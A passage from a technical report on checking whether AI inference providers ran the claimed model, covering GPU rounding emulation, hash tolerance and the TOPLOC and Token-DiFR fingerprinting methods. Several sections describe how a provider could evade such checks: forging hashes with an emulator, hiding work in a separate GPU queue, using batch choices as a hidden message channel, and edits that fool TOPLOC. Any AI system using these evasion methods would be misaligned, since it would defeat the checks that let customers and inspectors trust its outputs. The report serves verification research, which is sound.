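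Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, produced logits with the same SHA-256 hash on an Apple processor and an AMD one. Karim also split GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion weights, across three machines, and the hash at every layer matched a run on a single machine. There is much less evidence for GPUs, because the only comparison between a GPU and a CPU was one small matrix multiplication.

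The integer version is a slightly different model from the floating-point original. On a test of 512 tokens, the two versions had the same top token at 509 positions, and the other three were near-ties. A verifier can therefore use the integer version to check a provider only if the provider serves that version too.

At present, that would take more memory and much more time than ordinary inference. GLM-4.5-Air takes up 427 gigabytes in this form, twice as much as in BF16. The fastest run of the small Qwen model took 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens. At the speed that *LLM-42* measured for cuBLAS, an H100 could do the multiplications in about a millisecond. Karim doesn't claim to compete with ordinary inference on speed, and an implementation for tensor cores would presumably be much faster.

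Karim points out that integers alone don't guarantee agreement. All machines must also use the same widths and rounding rules, and do the work on the same schedule. The schedule matters because Tritify sets the scale for a block of intermediate results from the largest number in the block, so grouping the numbers differently can change how they are rounded. Suppose a format has 100 steps on each side of zero. If the largest number in a block is 2, each step is 0.02, and 1.234 becomes 62 steps, or 1.24. If a larger block also contains a 3, each step is 0.03, and the same number becomes 41 steps, or 1.23.

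If a server put several customers' requests in one block, a large number in one request could change the results of another. This would be worse than in floating point, where Cankaya found that the content of other requests made no difference. Replay could also fail, because a verifier that processes a whole answer at once might find a different largest number than a provider that generated it one token at a time. A separate scale for each token would avoid both problems, since it would depend only on that token's own numbers. The order of addition matters again if software rounds subtotals before combining them, for example to reduce traffic between GPUs.

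### Objections to a common standard

Exact agreement requires every provider and verifier to use the same arithmetic. A provider can't update a library on its own, because the new version may change every hash. Providers need to share only the order of operations and the rounding rules, not the code, which partly solves this problem. DeepSeek's two attention kernels divide the work differently but give the same bits, and tritify's hash stayed the same whether it ran on one thread or sixteen. Different companies could in principle write their own software to a published standard, as they do for file formats. For floating-point work on tensor cores, each generation of chips would still need its own standard.

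A fixed order also excludes any faster kernel that adds in a different order. This is a serious drawback because hosts of the same open model compete largely on price. The specification could allow a list of approved versions, with the provider declaring which one it used. But the verifier would have to keep every version running, and *Detent* notes that only measurement can show which kernels produce the same bits. The results from DeepSeek and Thinking Machines suggest that a company with good engineers would lose little by fixing the order on one type of chip, but nobody has yet shown this across different chips.

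A third difficulty is that a provider might run the reproducible version only for customers who ask for it. *LLM-42* makes this a per-request setting and argues that most users don't need identical answers and may prefer variety. That makes sense for debugging, but in verification the provider could tell from the setting which answers someone might check, so the provider has to run the reproducible version for all its traffic. Customers would still get varied answers, because SGLang's deterministic sampler, which LLM-42 also uses, derives its random numbers from a seed that can differ for each request.

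Companies that train their own models have another reason to accept the drawbacks of making outputs bit-identical, because exact agreement between generation and training makes reinforcement learning more stable. A host that only serves other companies' models doesn't get this benefit, so it would make its outputs bit-identical only if customers or regulators insisted.

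## Can the verifier reproduce the provider's rounding errors?

A verifier can reproduce the provider's rounding errors if it knows the provider's hardware, software and batch sizes. The provider keeps its fast kernels and records these details for each request, so the verifier can rerun a request on the same type of GPU. If the verifier can't get that GPU, or doesn't trust one that the provider supplies, it can recompute every rounding step on an ordinary processor. So far, researchers have done this recomputation for matrix multiplication on several NVIDIA chips and for one small language model.

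### Probing a tensor core

Hawkeye, the system that Badash and colleagues built, works out a tensor core's unpublished rules from small multiplications. Each one is set up so that the answer depends on a single rule. To find how many binary places the circuit keeps, the test runs as follows:

1. Make one product equal to 1, another equal to −1 and a third equal to 2⁻ᶜ, with everything else zero. The true sum is 2⁻ᶜ.
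2. Start with c = 1 and increase it. The circuit lines up all the products with the largest one before adding, so a small enough third product drops off the end and the answer becomes 0.
3. On the A100's generation of chips, called Ampere, 2⁻²⁴ survives and 2⁻²⁵ does not. The circuit therefore keeps 24 binary places.
4. Set the third product to 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁶, which is three quarters of the last place. Rounding to the nearest value would give 2⁻²⁴, but the circuit returns 0, so it simply cuts off whatever doesn't fit.

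The results for Ampere and for the H100's generation, Hopper, agree with the figures from Khattak and Mikaitis.

To find the order of addition, Hawkeye tests possible groups of products. It gives the members of a group large values that cancel out and everything else tiny values, then compares the result with a run in which the group's members are all zero. The results match only if the circuit finishes adding the group before adding anything else, because otherwise the tiny values are lost when they are added to the large ones. On Ampere, the only group that passed was the running total and the first eight products, so the circuit adds 16 products in two stages.

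Numbers near the bottom of the range need their own tests. The smallest positive number FP32 can hold is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, but much smaller products can still affect a sum. When Badash and colleagues had an Ampere chip add 2⁻¹⁴⁸ and −2⁻¹⁵⁶ in BF16, the result was 2⁻¹⁴⁹, half the larger number. With −2⁻¹⁵⁷ instead, the result was 2⁻¹⁴⁸. An emulator has to use the same cutoff to match the chip's results.

Hawkeye's simulator matched the GPU on 100,000 random 16 by 16 multiplications and on products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The tests covered the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace (L40S) generations in FP16, BF16 and FP8. One 4,096 by 4,096 product applies the rules for a group of 16 products about four billion times, so common mistakes in the simulator would have shown up, but rare ones are harder to exclude. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an existing model of the V100 gave wrong answers for certain combinations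 of inputs. An exact check would reject an honest provider over one such error.

Badash and colleagues got these matches with kernels they wrote themselves to call the tensor cores directly. They left attention and complete models to later work.

### Emulating a whole model

Cankaya built an emulator that runs a language model on a CPU and predicts every bit that the GPU would produce. It has four main parts:

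- **Tensor cores.** Each chip has a profile of its rules, based on published studies such as Khattak and Mikaitis's.
- **Approximate functions.** Cankaya fed every possible 32-bit input to the GPU's exponential circuit and saved the answers in a 4-gigabyte table. The emulator looks up the chip's answer, including its error.
- **Kernel choices.** NVIDIA's cuBLAS library can report which kernel it would use for a given matrix shape. Cankaya found no pattern in the choices, so the emulator uses a catalogue of them for each type of chip.
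- **Attention.** The emulated program, FlashAttention-2, goes through the text in blocks and rescales its running totals at each new block. NVIDIA's compiler had merged one of these multiplications with the addition after it, so the GPU rounded once where the source code suggests twice. The emulator had to do the same.

The catalogue is essential. Cankaya compared an L40 GPU's results on a 256-token input with those of an emulator that assumed the GPU ran kernels from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library. The emulator had the chip's arithmetic right, but 71 per cent of the numbers in one of the multiplications differed.

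Cankaya tested the emulator against Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The emulator reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers in the attention part of one layer on an A100, with 4,000 tokens. It also matched a run through the entire model on an A100 exactly, with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. The one remaining mismatch in the tests with the catalogue was on an H100 with 100 tokens, where 37.9 per cent of the numbers in one multiplication differed. There, cuBLAS had picked a kernel from a closed family called nvjet, whose order of addition Cankaya didn't know.

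This is strong evidence that ordinary inference contains no hidden randomness, but the tests cover only part of a provider's work. Cankaya puts the average request on OpenRouter at about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer, far longer than the inputs in the full-model test. The tests also process a whole text at once, as a model does when it reads a prompt, and don't cover generating an answer token by token, which uses different kernels. They compare the emulator with Hugging Face Transformers, not with vLLM.

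### Closed and custom kernels

A verifier can work out the order in which a closed-source kernel adds numbers by running it on chosen inputs. Yang and colleagues did this for cuBLAS by setting every number in a sum to zero except a tiny number at the start and the pair +1,024 and −1,024 further along. If the library adds all three in the same part of the sum, the tiny number is lost to rounding when it is added to 1,024, and the result is 0. If the library adds the pair in a later part, the pair cancels out there and the result is the tiny number.

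In a sum of 576 terms on NVIDIA's GB300, with positions counted from 0, the tiny number first remained in the result when the pair started at position 192. It was lost again only when the pair occupied positions 383 and 384. So the library had split the sum into three parts of 192 terms each, and that pair lay across the boundary between the second and third parts.

Yang and colleagues then wrote open kernels that add in the same order. On a GB300 in FP16, the outputs were identical for 110,753 of 110,813 random matrix shapes. The other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS, which sometimes drops the last few terms of a very long sum. For example, when it summed 8,648 ones, it returned 8,640. A verifier has to reproduce this bug too, or it will reject an honest provider that uses cuBLAS.

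The bug also accounted for every mismatch on an H100, so the gap that nvjet left in Cankaya's emulator can probably be closed. But nobody has yet combined the two pieces of work. Yang and colleagues ran their kernels on GPUs and analysed attention only in theory.

Custom kernels are harder to reproduce because the verifier can't download them. The provider would have to share the source code, or at least a working copy that the verifier can probe, and it may refuse if it considers its kernels a trade secret.

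### What the provider must record

Cankaya lists five facts that the verifier needs:

1. The type of chip.
2. The exact weights, in the number format the provider used.
3. How the provider split the model across GPUs, both for reading prompts and for writing answers.
4. The software versions, including any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each forward pass.

The verifier also needs the sampling settings and seed, which the specification already contains. The first four facts rarely change while a server is running, so the server mostly has to record one extra whole number per generated token. If it processes prompts for some requests and generates tokens for others in the same pass, it also has to record the length and stage of each request.

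On real servers, the bits can also depend on how many tokens are already in the cache and on which kernel an autotuner happened to pick. Neither can be determined from the software version, so the provider would have to record both.

The provider has to make this record when it runs the request, because the verifier usually can't reconstruct it. If the batch size could be anything from 1 to 64 at each of 600 steps, there would be 64⁶⁰⁰ possible histories, and a single hash from the end of the computation wouldn't let the verifier search them one step at a time.

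### The cost of an audit

Cankaya's 3,200 spot checks, at 6,000 tokens each, would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Three 192-core server processors could do that in a day if emulation were as fast as ordinary arithmetic. Cankaya suggests multiplying by at least ten to account for the overhead, which means at least 30 processors.

That factor is a guess, and it could be much too low given Hawkeye's speed. Hawkeye takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. At that rate, the audit would need about 16,000 of those processors for a day. Hawkeye's code isn't optimized, so a better emulator should need far fewer.

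A single H100 could perform the same number of operations in about two hours, at the speed *LLM-42* measured for cuBLAS. Repeating the original token-by-token generation would take longer, because small batches use the chip inefficiently. Even so, a customer who can rent the same type of GPU has little reason to emulate it. Emulation is more useful to a treaty inspector who can't buy the other country's chips or doesn't trust them.

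### Rounding errors as evidence

A verifier that can predict the rounding errors can use them to check how the provider ran the model. If a provider reports an H100 but used an A100, its numbers won't match the verifier's prediction. Cankaya is particularly interested in batch size because a provider under a treaty might add unreported requests to its batches, which often changes the rounding errors in the results of the reported ones.

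*Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) proposed identifying a machine from the small numerical deviations in a neural network's output. It also proposed using inputs so close to the border between two categories that different machines would classify them differently. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues extended this to GPUs and language models in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024). When they knew the model, they could tell GPUs apart with 83.9 to 100 per cent accuracy, but they couldn't distinguish two GPUs that performed the same calculations in the same way.

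Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, did it from the text alone. They set up three small models on 30 combinations of serving program, attention program and GPU. Their prompts were designed to magnify rounding differences, for instance with yes-or-no questions on which the model was nearly undecided. A classifier then learned which answers came from which system. Its accuracy was as follows, with averages over the three models for the two temperatures and a range for new batch sizes:

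| Component | Random guess | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.9 | Temperature 0, new batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 25% | 100% | 76% | 90–99% |
| Attention program | 17% | 100% | 46% | 77–97% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 58% | 68–97% |

The classifier could get perfect scores at temperature 0 just by recognizing answers it had already seen from the same system. The last column better indicates how the method would perform on a real service, where the customer doesn't know the batch size. The method also requires the right model and system prompt, and a reference copy of each candidate system. It can therefore test a host's claim about its hardware only if the customer already trusts the host's claim about the model.

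A verifier can't detect every change to a machine from its rounding errors. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, a 2025 post on experiments with dozens of setups, lists several changes that left the numbers the same, including other work running at the same time on the same GPU in a separate queue. A provider could therefore hide a second job in that queue without changing the first job's hash.

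Batch-invariant kernels make honest machines easier to compare, but they also remove all evidence of batch size, which an inspector could use to detect unreported requests. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require kernels whose results depend on the batch. This would help an inspector, but an ordinary customer gains nothing from knowing how many other customers shared the GPU.

A match also doesn't prove that the reported chip did the work. An emulator lets any machine produce the same bits as an H100, so a provider could use one to forge its records. At its present speed, Hawkeye would be too slow to do this for more than a few requests. It would be easier to answer the customer under one set of conditions, then rerun the request under the reported ones to get the hash. The provider would have to pay for both runs, so this wouldn't save it money, but it could still hide something.

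### How many configurations may a provider claim?

The verifier can allow many configurations without letting the wrong model pass, because different weights change the numbers throughout the model, and the chance of matching the right 256-bit hash by accident is negligible even with a million configurations. Allowing kernels that nobody has examined is dangerous, because a provider could declare a custom kernel that skips part of the work, and the emulator would confirm that it ran. The specification therefore needs to list the acceptable kernels and require the provider to report which one it used.

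The list can be shorter than the number of settings suggests. Yang and colleagues compiled one FP16 matrix multiplication kernel with 6,304 combinations of tuning settings, and all of them gave the same bits, so a provider could tune that kernel for speed without telling the verifier. For attention, however, 2,720 combinations gave 266 different results. Yang and colleagues also wrote a program that checks whether compiled kernels must give the same bits. Across 51,152 compiled versions, it never wrongly declared two kernels equivalent, but it often failed to identify equivalent ones, especially for attention.

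A choice of configurations could also let a provider hide a short message in an answer. When two tokens are nearly tied, the provider could pick whichever batch size produces the one it wants. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, the top two tokens were very close at about 1 per cent of positions, so a 600-token answer could carry about six hidden bits, one for each near-tie. If the provider could choose every token freely, the limit would be around 10,000 bits.

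### Models and chips outside the tests

No one has shown exact emulation of a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2. Cankaya read the Hugging Face code for the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 and found no operation that the emulator lacks, but vLLM uses a different, fused kernel for the same step. The verifier may also need to know how many tokens went to each sub-network, which depends on the other requests in the batch. Recording whole batches would solve this, but the verifier would then see other customers' prompts.

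For other companies' chips, researchers have reproduced the arithmetic of the matrix circuits but not of whole models. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* describes software that matched three generations of AMD's circuits on 10 million sets of random inputs. It also corrects an earlier study of the MI100, which had concluded that the chip keeps three extra bits when it adds. In the new tests on 16-bit inputs, the chip added each small group of products exactly and rounded once, at the end. A verifier using an emulator based on the earlier description would have rejected honest providers running the MI100.

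A verifier can't reproduce the rounding errors of kernels that use atomic adds, because the order of the additions depends on which processors finish first, and nobody records that order. Kimi K2 Thinking's results varied in Cankaya's tests, so a provider hosting the model would have to replace the kernel that unpacks its weights before this kind of check could work.

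## Does rounding before hashing, or a hash that tolerates small differences, solve it?

Rounding before hashing works only if honest machines agree to many more digits than the hash uses. Otherwise, at least one number usually lies so close to a rounding boundary that two honest machines round it differently. A provider can fix this by recording which way it rounded each number, but the records take far more space than the answer. A fingerprint that the verifier compares within a tolerance is tiny and rarely rejects honest work. But a tolerance wide enough to accept every honest machine can also let a compressed model pass.

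### Rounding to a coarser grid

Rounding before hashing can make the hashes from honest providers' machines match, since their results mostly differ in the last digits, but it fails when two close numbers round to different values. If one machine gets 1.2341 and another gets 1.2343, both round to 1.23 and the hashes match. If they get 1.2349 and 1.2351, one rounds to 1.23 and the other to 1.24, so the hashes differ even though the numbers are just as close.

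Rounding divides the number line into cells of some width D and replaces every value in a cell with the same number. Two honest values a distance d apart round differently if a cell boundary lies between them. There is one boundary in every stretch of length D, and its position has nothing to do with the two values, so the chance of this is d/D (as long as d is smaller than D). A hash of *n* values matches only if all of them round the same way. If the values are independent, the chance of a mismatch is:

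P(mismatch) = 1 − (1 − d/D)ⁿ

Suppose that the cells are 10,000 times as wide as the honest difference, so d/D is 0.0001. The internal state of Llama 3.1 8B for one token contains 4,096 numbers. The chance that two honest machines get different hashes for it is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about one in three. Widening the cells helps, but they have to become extremely wide:

| Cell width relative to honest difference | Mismatch for one token | Mismatch for 600 tokens |
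|---|---|---|
| 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 34% | practically 100% |
| 1 million | 0.4% | 91% |
| 100 million | 0.004% | 2.4% |

Rounding to cells that wide leaves almost nothing to hash. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.4 to 0.8 per cent apart, so if one number in ten differs by one such step between two honest machines, the average difference is 0.04 to 0.08 per cent. Cells 10,000 times as wide as that average difference would be four to eight times as large as the numbers themselves. Most of the numbers would round to zero, and a third of honest states would still fail the hash comparison.

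Wider cells also let more cheating pass. If a departure from the specification moves the numbers *r* times as far as an honest change of chip does, and honest work passes with probability *p*, the formula implies that the departure passes with a probability of about pʳ, whatever the cell width. In Cankaya's replays, weights made by the wrong 4-bit method moved the results 26.7 times as far as a change of chip. If the cells were wide enough for 99 per cent of honest states to pass, about 76 per cent of the wrong ones (0.99²⁶·⁷) would pass too.

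A verifier that had all 4,096 numbers could easily detect a 27-fold difference by averaging over them. Comparing hashes shows only whether any number crossed a rounding boundary, not how many did or how far they moved. Rounding and hashing would work well if the departure were 1,000 times as large as the honest difference, because only about 0.004 per cent of false states would then pass. This suggests making the honest differences smaller before rounding.

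### Recording which way each number went

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) use rounding for training in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They wanted an auditor with a different GPU to repeat a training run and get exactly the same weights. Both sides compute in FP64, which has 53 significant bits, and round to FP32 after each layer. The GPUs' results first differ in the last bits of the FP64 numbers, so rounding removes nearly all the differences.

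Rounding before hashing removes most mismatches, but a few remain because the two values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. A single mismatch can affect all later training steps. In the tests, the weights on different GPUs still drifted apart with rounding alone.

The trainer therefore records "up", "down" or "ignore" for every number it rounds. If the auditor would round a number the other way, it follows the record instead. The trainer records "ignore" for values very close to a grid point, where a recorded direction could create a mismatch. Suppose the grid consists of whole numbers, and the trainer gets 5.01 where the auditor gets 4.99. Both would round to 5 without any help, but if the trainer had recorded "down", the auditor would round 4.99 down to 4.

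Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three types of GPU: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times.

The main drawback is the storage required. Five three-way entries have 243 possible combinations, so they fit in one byte. Even so, after further compression, the records for a single training step took up about 20 megabytes for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. The auditor needs very few of these entries. In one GPT-2 step, it needed about 21 of roughly 92 million to correct its own rounding. The trainer still has to record them all because it can't predict which values will round differently on the auditor's GPU.

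These counts agree with the boundary formula. About one value in four million crossed a boundary, but each step has 92 million values, so nearly every step contains a crossing. When the researchers dropped five more bits, which makes the cells 32 times as wide, the auditor needed no corrections. Plain rounding can therefore be enough when the arithmetic is far more precise than the grid.

The published tests cover only training and fine-tuning. The method should in principle also work for inference, which uses the same kinds of operations as the forward half of a training step, but it would be expensive for providers. Most providers use BF16, so they would have to switch to slower arithmetic such as FP32 and then round. The matrix multiplications alone in Llama 3.1 8B produce about 1.4 million numbers per token. At 1.6 bits per number, the records for a 600-token answer would take up about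 165 megabytes before further compression, compared with a few kilobytes for the text. The provider would have to keep the records for every answer until the verifier chose which ones to check. Badash and colleagues also object to how much storage this approach needs.

A provider could also falsify the entries for borderline values. With *n* such values, it can choose among 2ⁿ results that the auditor would accept. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives a dishonest trainer little power, because borderline values are rare and everything else must still follow the specification. During inference, a provider might use the same freedom to influence which of two nearly tied tokens is selected, much as it could by choosing the batch size.

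### Hashes that give similar inputs similar results

A locality-sensitive hash is designed to do the opposite of a cryptographic one. *TENNOR* (2026), a paper on trustworthy execution of neural networks, defines it as a family of random hash functions under which similar items are more likely to get the same hash than dissimilar ones. Formally, the family has two distances, *r* and the larger c·r, and two probabilities, p₁ and p₂. For a function *h* picked at random from the family and any two items *x* and *y*:

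- If *x* and *y* are at most *r* apart, then h(x) = h(y) with probability at least p₁.
- If they are more than c·r apart, then h(x) = h(y) with probability at most p₂.

The family is useful when p₁ is larger than p₂.

Rounding to a grid with a random starting point fits this definition, since two values a distance d apart get the same result with probability 1 − d/D. A single locality-sensitive hash therefore doesn't avoid the boundary problem. To avoid it, the verifier has to compute many short hashes, compare them one at a time and accept the work if enough agree. A boundary crossing then causes one disagreement instead of a rejection.

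In SimHash, for example, which is one of the families *TENNOR* lists, each hash is a single bit that records which side of a random plane a vector lies on. Two vectors at an angle of 1.8 degrees differ in 1 per cent of these bits on average, and two at right angles differ in half. With 64 bits, the close pair would usually differ in none or one, and the perpendicular pair in about 32. A verifier that allowed up to ten differing bits would almost never confuse the two cases.

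This tolerance weakens security, because it is easy to find different inputs with the same locality-sensitive hash. A match therefore shows that the provider's numbers were close to the right ones, but not that they came from the right computation.

*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) was an early use of an approximate hash to check a neural network. A fixed random function turns the model's output into a 64-bit code, and a small second network learns to predict that code from the input, so the verifier doesn't have to rerun the model. The verifier computes both codes and accepts the result if they differ in few enough bits. For AlexNet, an image classifier, this took about 1 per cent of the arithmetic needed for inference. A second check adds redundant outputs to the model, so that someone who alters the answer has to alter many outputs consistently.

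Comiter and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the two checks separate attacks from honest results. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest result, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Random answers gave an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Genuine answers to a different image, which only the 64-bit code can catch, gave 0.87 to 0.88. The code is too coarse for the problem in this report, because small changes to the output leave the code unchanged. It could expose a provider that didn't run any model on the input, but a slightly compressed copy of the right model would usually pass.

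### How TOPLOC works

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a locality-sensitive scheme for language models. The provider records a few of the model's internal numbers as it generates the answer, and the verifier compares them with its own numbers from a replay. For Llama 3.1 8B in BF16, the steps are:

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the model's final internal states, from which it computes the logits. There are 32 × 4,096, or 131,072, of these numbers.
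2. It picks the 128 largest and notes their positions.
3. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the position as *x* and the number's bits, read as an integer, as *y*. It sends the polynomial's coefficients to the verifier.
4. The verifier replays the text, picks the 128 largest numbers from its own run, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. This gives it the provider's numbers.
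5. It compares each pair of numbers and rejects the work if the differences exceed fixed limits.

The polynomial saves space because the provider doesn't have to send the positions. For example, if position 1 holds 3 and position 4 holds 9, the line 2x + 1 passes through both points, so a verifier that already knows the positions needs only the coefficients 2 and 1. A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients, and each fits in two bytes because the calculation uses integers that wrap around at a fixed limit. Two more bytes specify how to reduce the positions to the same range. The total is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, while the full internal states for those 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

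Honest machines may rank different numbers as the 128th largest. The verifier then looks up a position that the provider didn't include, where the polynomial gives a meaningless number. This affects only one comparison out of 128.

The verifier compares the exponents of each pair of numbers separately from their digits, called the mantissa. In BF16, the stored mantissa is an integer from 0 to 127. The verifier counts how many exponents differ and, where they agree, calculates the difference between the mantissas. Ong and colleagues allow up to 38 differing exponents, a mean mantissa difference of 10 and a median of 8.

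Suppose the provider's number is 20 and the verifier's is 20.5. Both have the same exponent, and their mantissas are 32 and 36, well within the limits. The numbers 31.875 and 32 are closer together, but their exponents differ because a new exponent starts at 32. This is the cell-boundary problem again, but here it counts as only one of the 38 differences the verifier allows.

Ten mantissa steps are 4 to 8 per cent of a number's value, so the limits are loose enough that the provider's largest numbers can typically be off by several per cent without failing the check.

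### Cost and use in practice

Making the fingerprint barely slows the provider. The company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights on answers generated by outside contributors' GPUs, and used TOPLOC to check that the contributors ran the right model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Each machine's CPU built the fingerprints while its GPU continued generating, so throughput fell by only about 1 per cent.

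The verifier has to replay the text, and estimates of how much work this saves compared with generating it vary widely:

- Ong and colleagues report a verification time of 81 milliseconds. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, a paper on a competing method, list the same figure for Llama 2 13B, where inference took 10.2 seconds. That is about 125 times as long.
- Jaghouar and colleagues say that verification is up to 100 times faster than generation.
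- Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) gives a typical saving of 25 times across the models in a large project.

All three figures are much higher than the three- to fivefold gain Karvonen and colleagues give for replay, probably because the higher figures compare the time for a single answer rather than the throughput of a busy server. The machines in SYNTHETIC-2 also passed intermediate results to each other over long distances, which makes generation less efficient than in a data centre.

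That project gives the best evidence that a tolerance can prevent false rejections across different hardware. Contributors used 1,253 GPUs, ranging from consumer cards to H200s, to generate four million answers. According to Prime Intellect, TOPLOC falsely rejected 37 of them, or about one in 108,000. A text hash would have been useless on such a mixture of GPUs. The rate is also well below the limit of one in 5,800 calculated earlier for a series of 300 checks. However, it is based on all four million answers, so the rate per check would be higher if the validators checked only a sample.

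But a check with generous limits will rarely reject honest work. To judge how well TOPLOC tests which model ran, a verifier also needs to know how many dishonest answers it accepts, and the release gives no figure for that.

### What TOPLOC catches and misses

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every altered model, prompt and number format in tests on Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B. It rejected none of the honest runs, which used A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs. The altered prompts included hidden instructions to praise tacos, advertise a brand of vitamins, and avoid the subject of homelessness.

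Karvonen and colleagues reach a much less favourable conclusion about number formats. They say that TOPLOC's single set of limits, which is meant to suit every model, fails to detect small departures such as quantization. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the researchers tested different formats:

| Researchers | Formats compared | Result for TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | FP32 and BF16 | 100% detection |
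| Karvonen and colleagues | BF16 against 4-bit weights and an FP8 KV cache | poor with the single set of limits, good with limits fitted to each model |
| Baser and colleagues | INT4 | 62% detection |

Distinguishing FP32 from BF16 is little evidence that a verifier can detect the formats a provider would use to save money. Honest FP32 runs differ very slightly, so a verifier expecting FP32 can set a strict limit that BF16 results will exceed. A verifier expecting BF16 has to allow much larger differences between honest runs, which leaves more room for a compressed model to pass. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the margin between BF16 and FP8 is small, but Jaghouar and colleagues still say that TOPLOC can "reliably detect" quantized models, citing the original paper for the method.

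The weakness is mainly in the limits, because the fingerprints themselves contain enough information to detect quantization. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on TOPLOC's measurements for each model, it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a few tokens. An FP8 KV cache was harder. They varied how much data the provider recorded and measured how well the classifier judged stretches of 32 tokens. Their score is a version of AUC that considers only false rejection rates below 1 per cent. The smallest fingerprints that reached each score, in bytes per token, were:

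| Model and hardware | Score of 0.95 | Score of 0.99 | Score of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both on H200s | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200s | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 14.5 | 32 |

With matching chips, the provider can record fingerprints for only some tokens and send less than a byte per token. Reaching a score of 0.999 for the same Qwen model on different chips takes about 57 times as much data, because honest results differ more. TOPLOC's usual 8 bytes per token would reach a score of only around 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprints, which use random projections, needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC's.

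TOPLOC examines only the final internal states, so a provider can take shortcuts earlier in the model if they barely change the largest values in those states. Baser and colleagues tested three such shortcuts. TOPLOC detected 97 per cent of cases in which the provider skipped layers, but only 73 per cent when it replaced weight matrices with products of thinner ones and 62 per cent when it used INT4. Their own method, which recomputes parts of selected layers, detected 99, 92 and 90 per cent respectively. They have an interest in showing TOPLOC's weaknesses, but the pattern makes sense, since a good approximation changes the final state less than a missing layer does.

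A detection rate of 62 per cent may be enough for a verifier that checks the same provider repeatedly. If each check were independent, a provider that always used INT4 would have a 0.8 per cent chance (0.38⁵) of passing five checks. The chance would be higher if TOPLOC kept missing the same kinds of prompt. A provider that used INT4 only when its servers were busy would also go undetected for longer.

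Baser and colleagues also designed attacks on TOPLOC. They searched for small edits to a prompt, such as swapped names, that change the answer's meaning but leave the largest final numbers almost the same. In the strictest version, the attacker copies those numbers from a clean run. Copying them can hide a tampered answer, but it doesn't save money, because the attacker has to run the right model first.

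Like other fingerprints of internal numbers, TOPLOC doesn't show that the claimed model chose the tokens, so another model could have written the text. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added a check on the probability that the claimed model gives each token. When the claimed model writes the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1. When a smaller model writes it, a second cluster appears near 0. They also reject an answer if it ends with a stop token that the claimed model gave a probability of 0.1 or less, since a provider could save work by stopping early.

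No single set of limits can suit every combination of model and chip, because differences between honest runs on one can be as large as the effect of quantization on another. Karvonen and colleagues found that limits fitted to each combination work much better, but the verifier then has to measure honest runs on the hardware that providers use.

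## How well do statistical checks separate honest noise from cheating?

Statistical checks reliably catch large departures from the specification, such as 4-bit weights or the wrong seed, but they can miss smaller ones because honest machines also differ from each other. The checks score many tokens and compare the average with scores from machines known to be honest, so not every token has to match. The smallest departure they can catch depends largely on how many kinds of hardware and software the verifier accepts.

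### Scoring one token

The main method of Karvonen and colleagues, Token-DiFR (DiFR stands for divergence from reference), needs only the provider's text and the seed. The verifier replays the finished answer to get its own logits at every position. It then adds the random numbers that the seed produces, as the provider's sampler should have done, and finds the token with the highest total. Call this token *v* and the provider's token *p*. The score is the gap between their totals:

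gap = (ℓᵥ + T · gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T · gₚ)

The gap is zero when both parties choose the same token, and it can't be negative. Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens, the temperature is 1, and the verifier gets these numbers:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 5.0 | −0.3 | 4.7 |
| blue | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| green | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The verifier would pick "blue". If the provider also returned "blue", the gap is 0. If it returned "red", the gap is 0.1, which rounding on an honest machine could easily cause. For example, the machine might compute a logit of 5.06 for "red" and 4.55 for "blue", and "red" would then score higher, 4.76 to 4.75. If the provider returned "green", the gap is 1.7, far more than rounding normally explains.

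The model gives "green" a probability of about 3 per cent, so its appearance wouldn't be suspicious if the verifier didn't have the seed. But the verifier can use the seed to tell that "green" shouldn't have appeared here.

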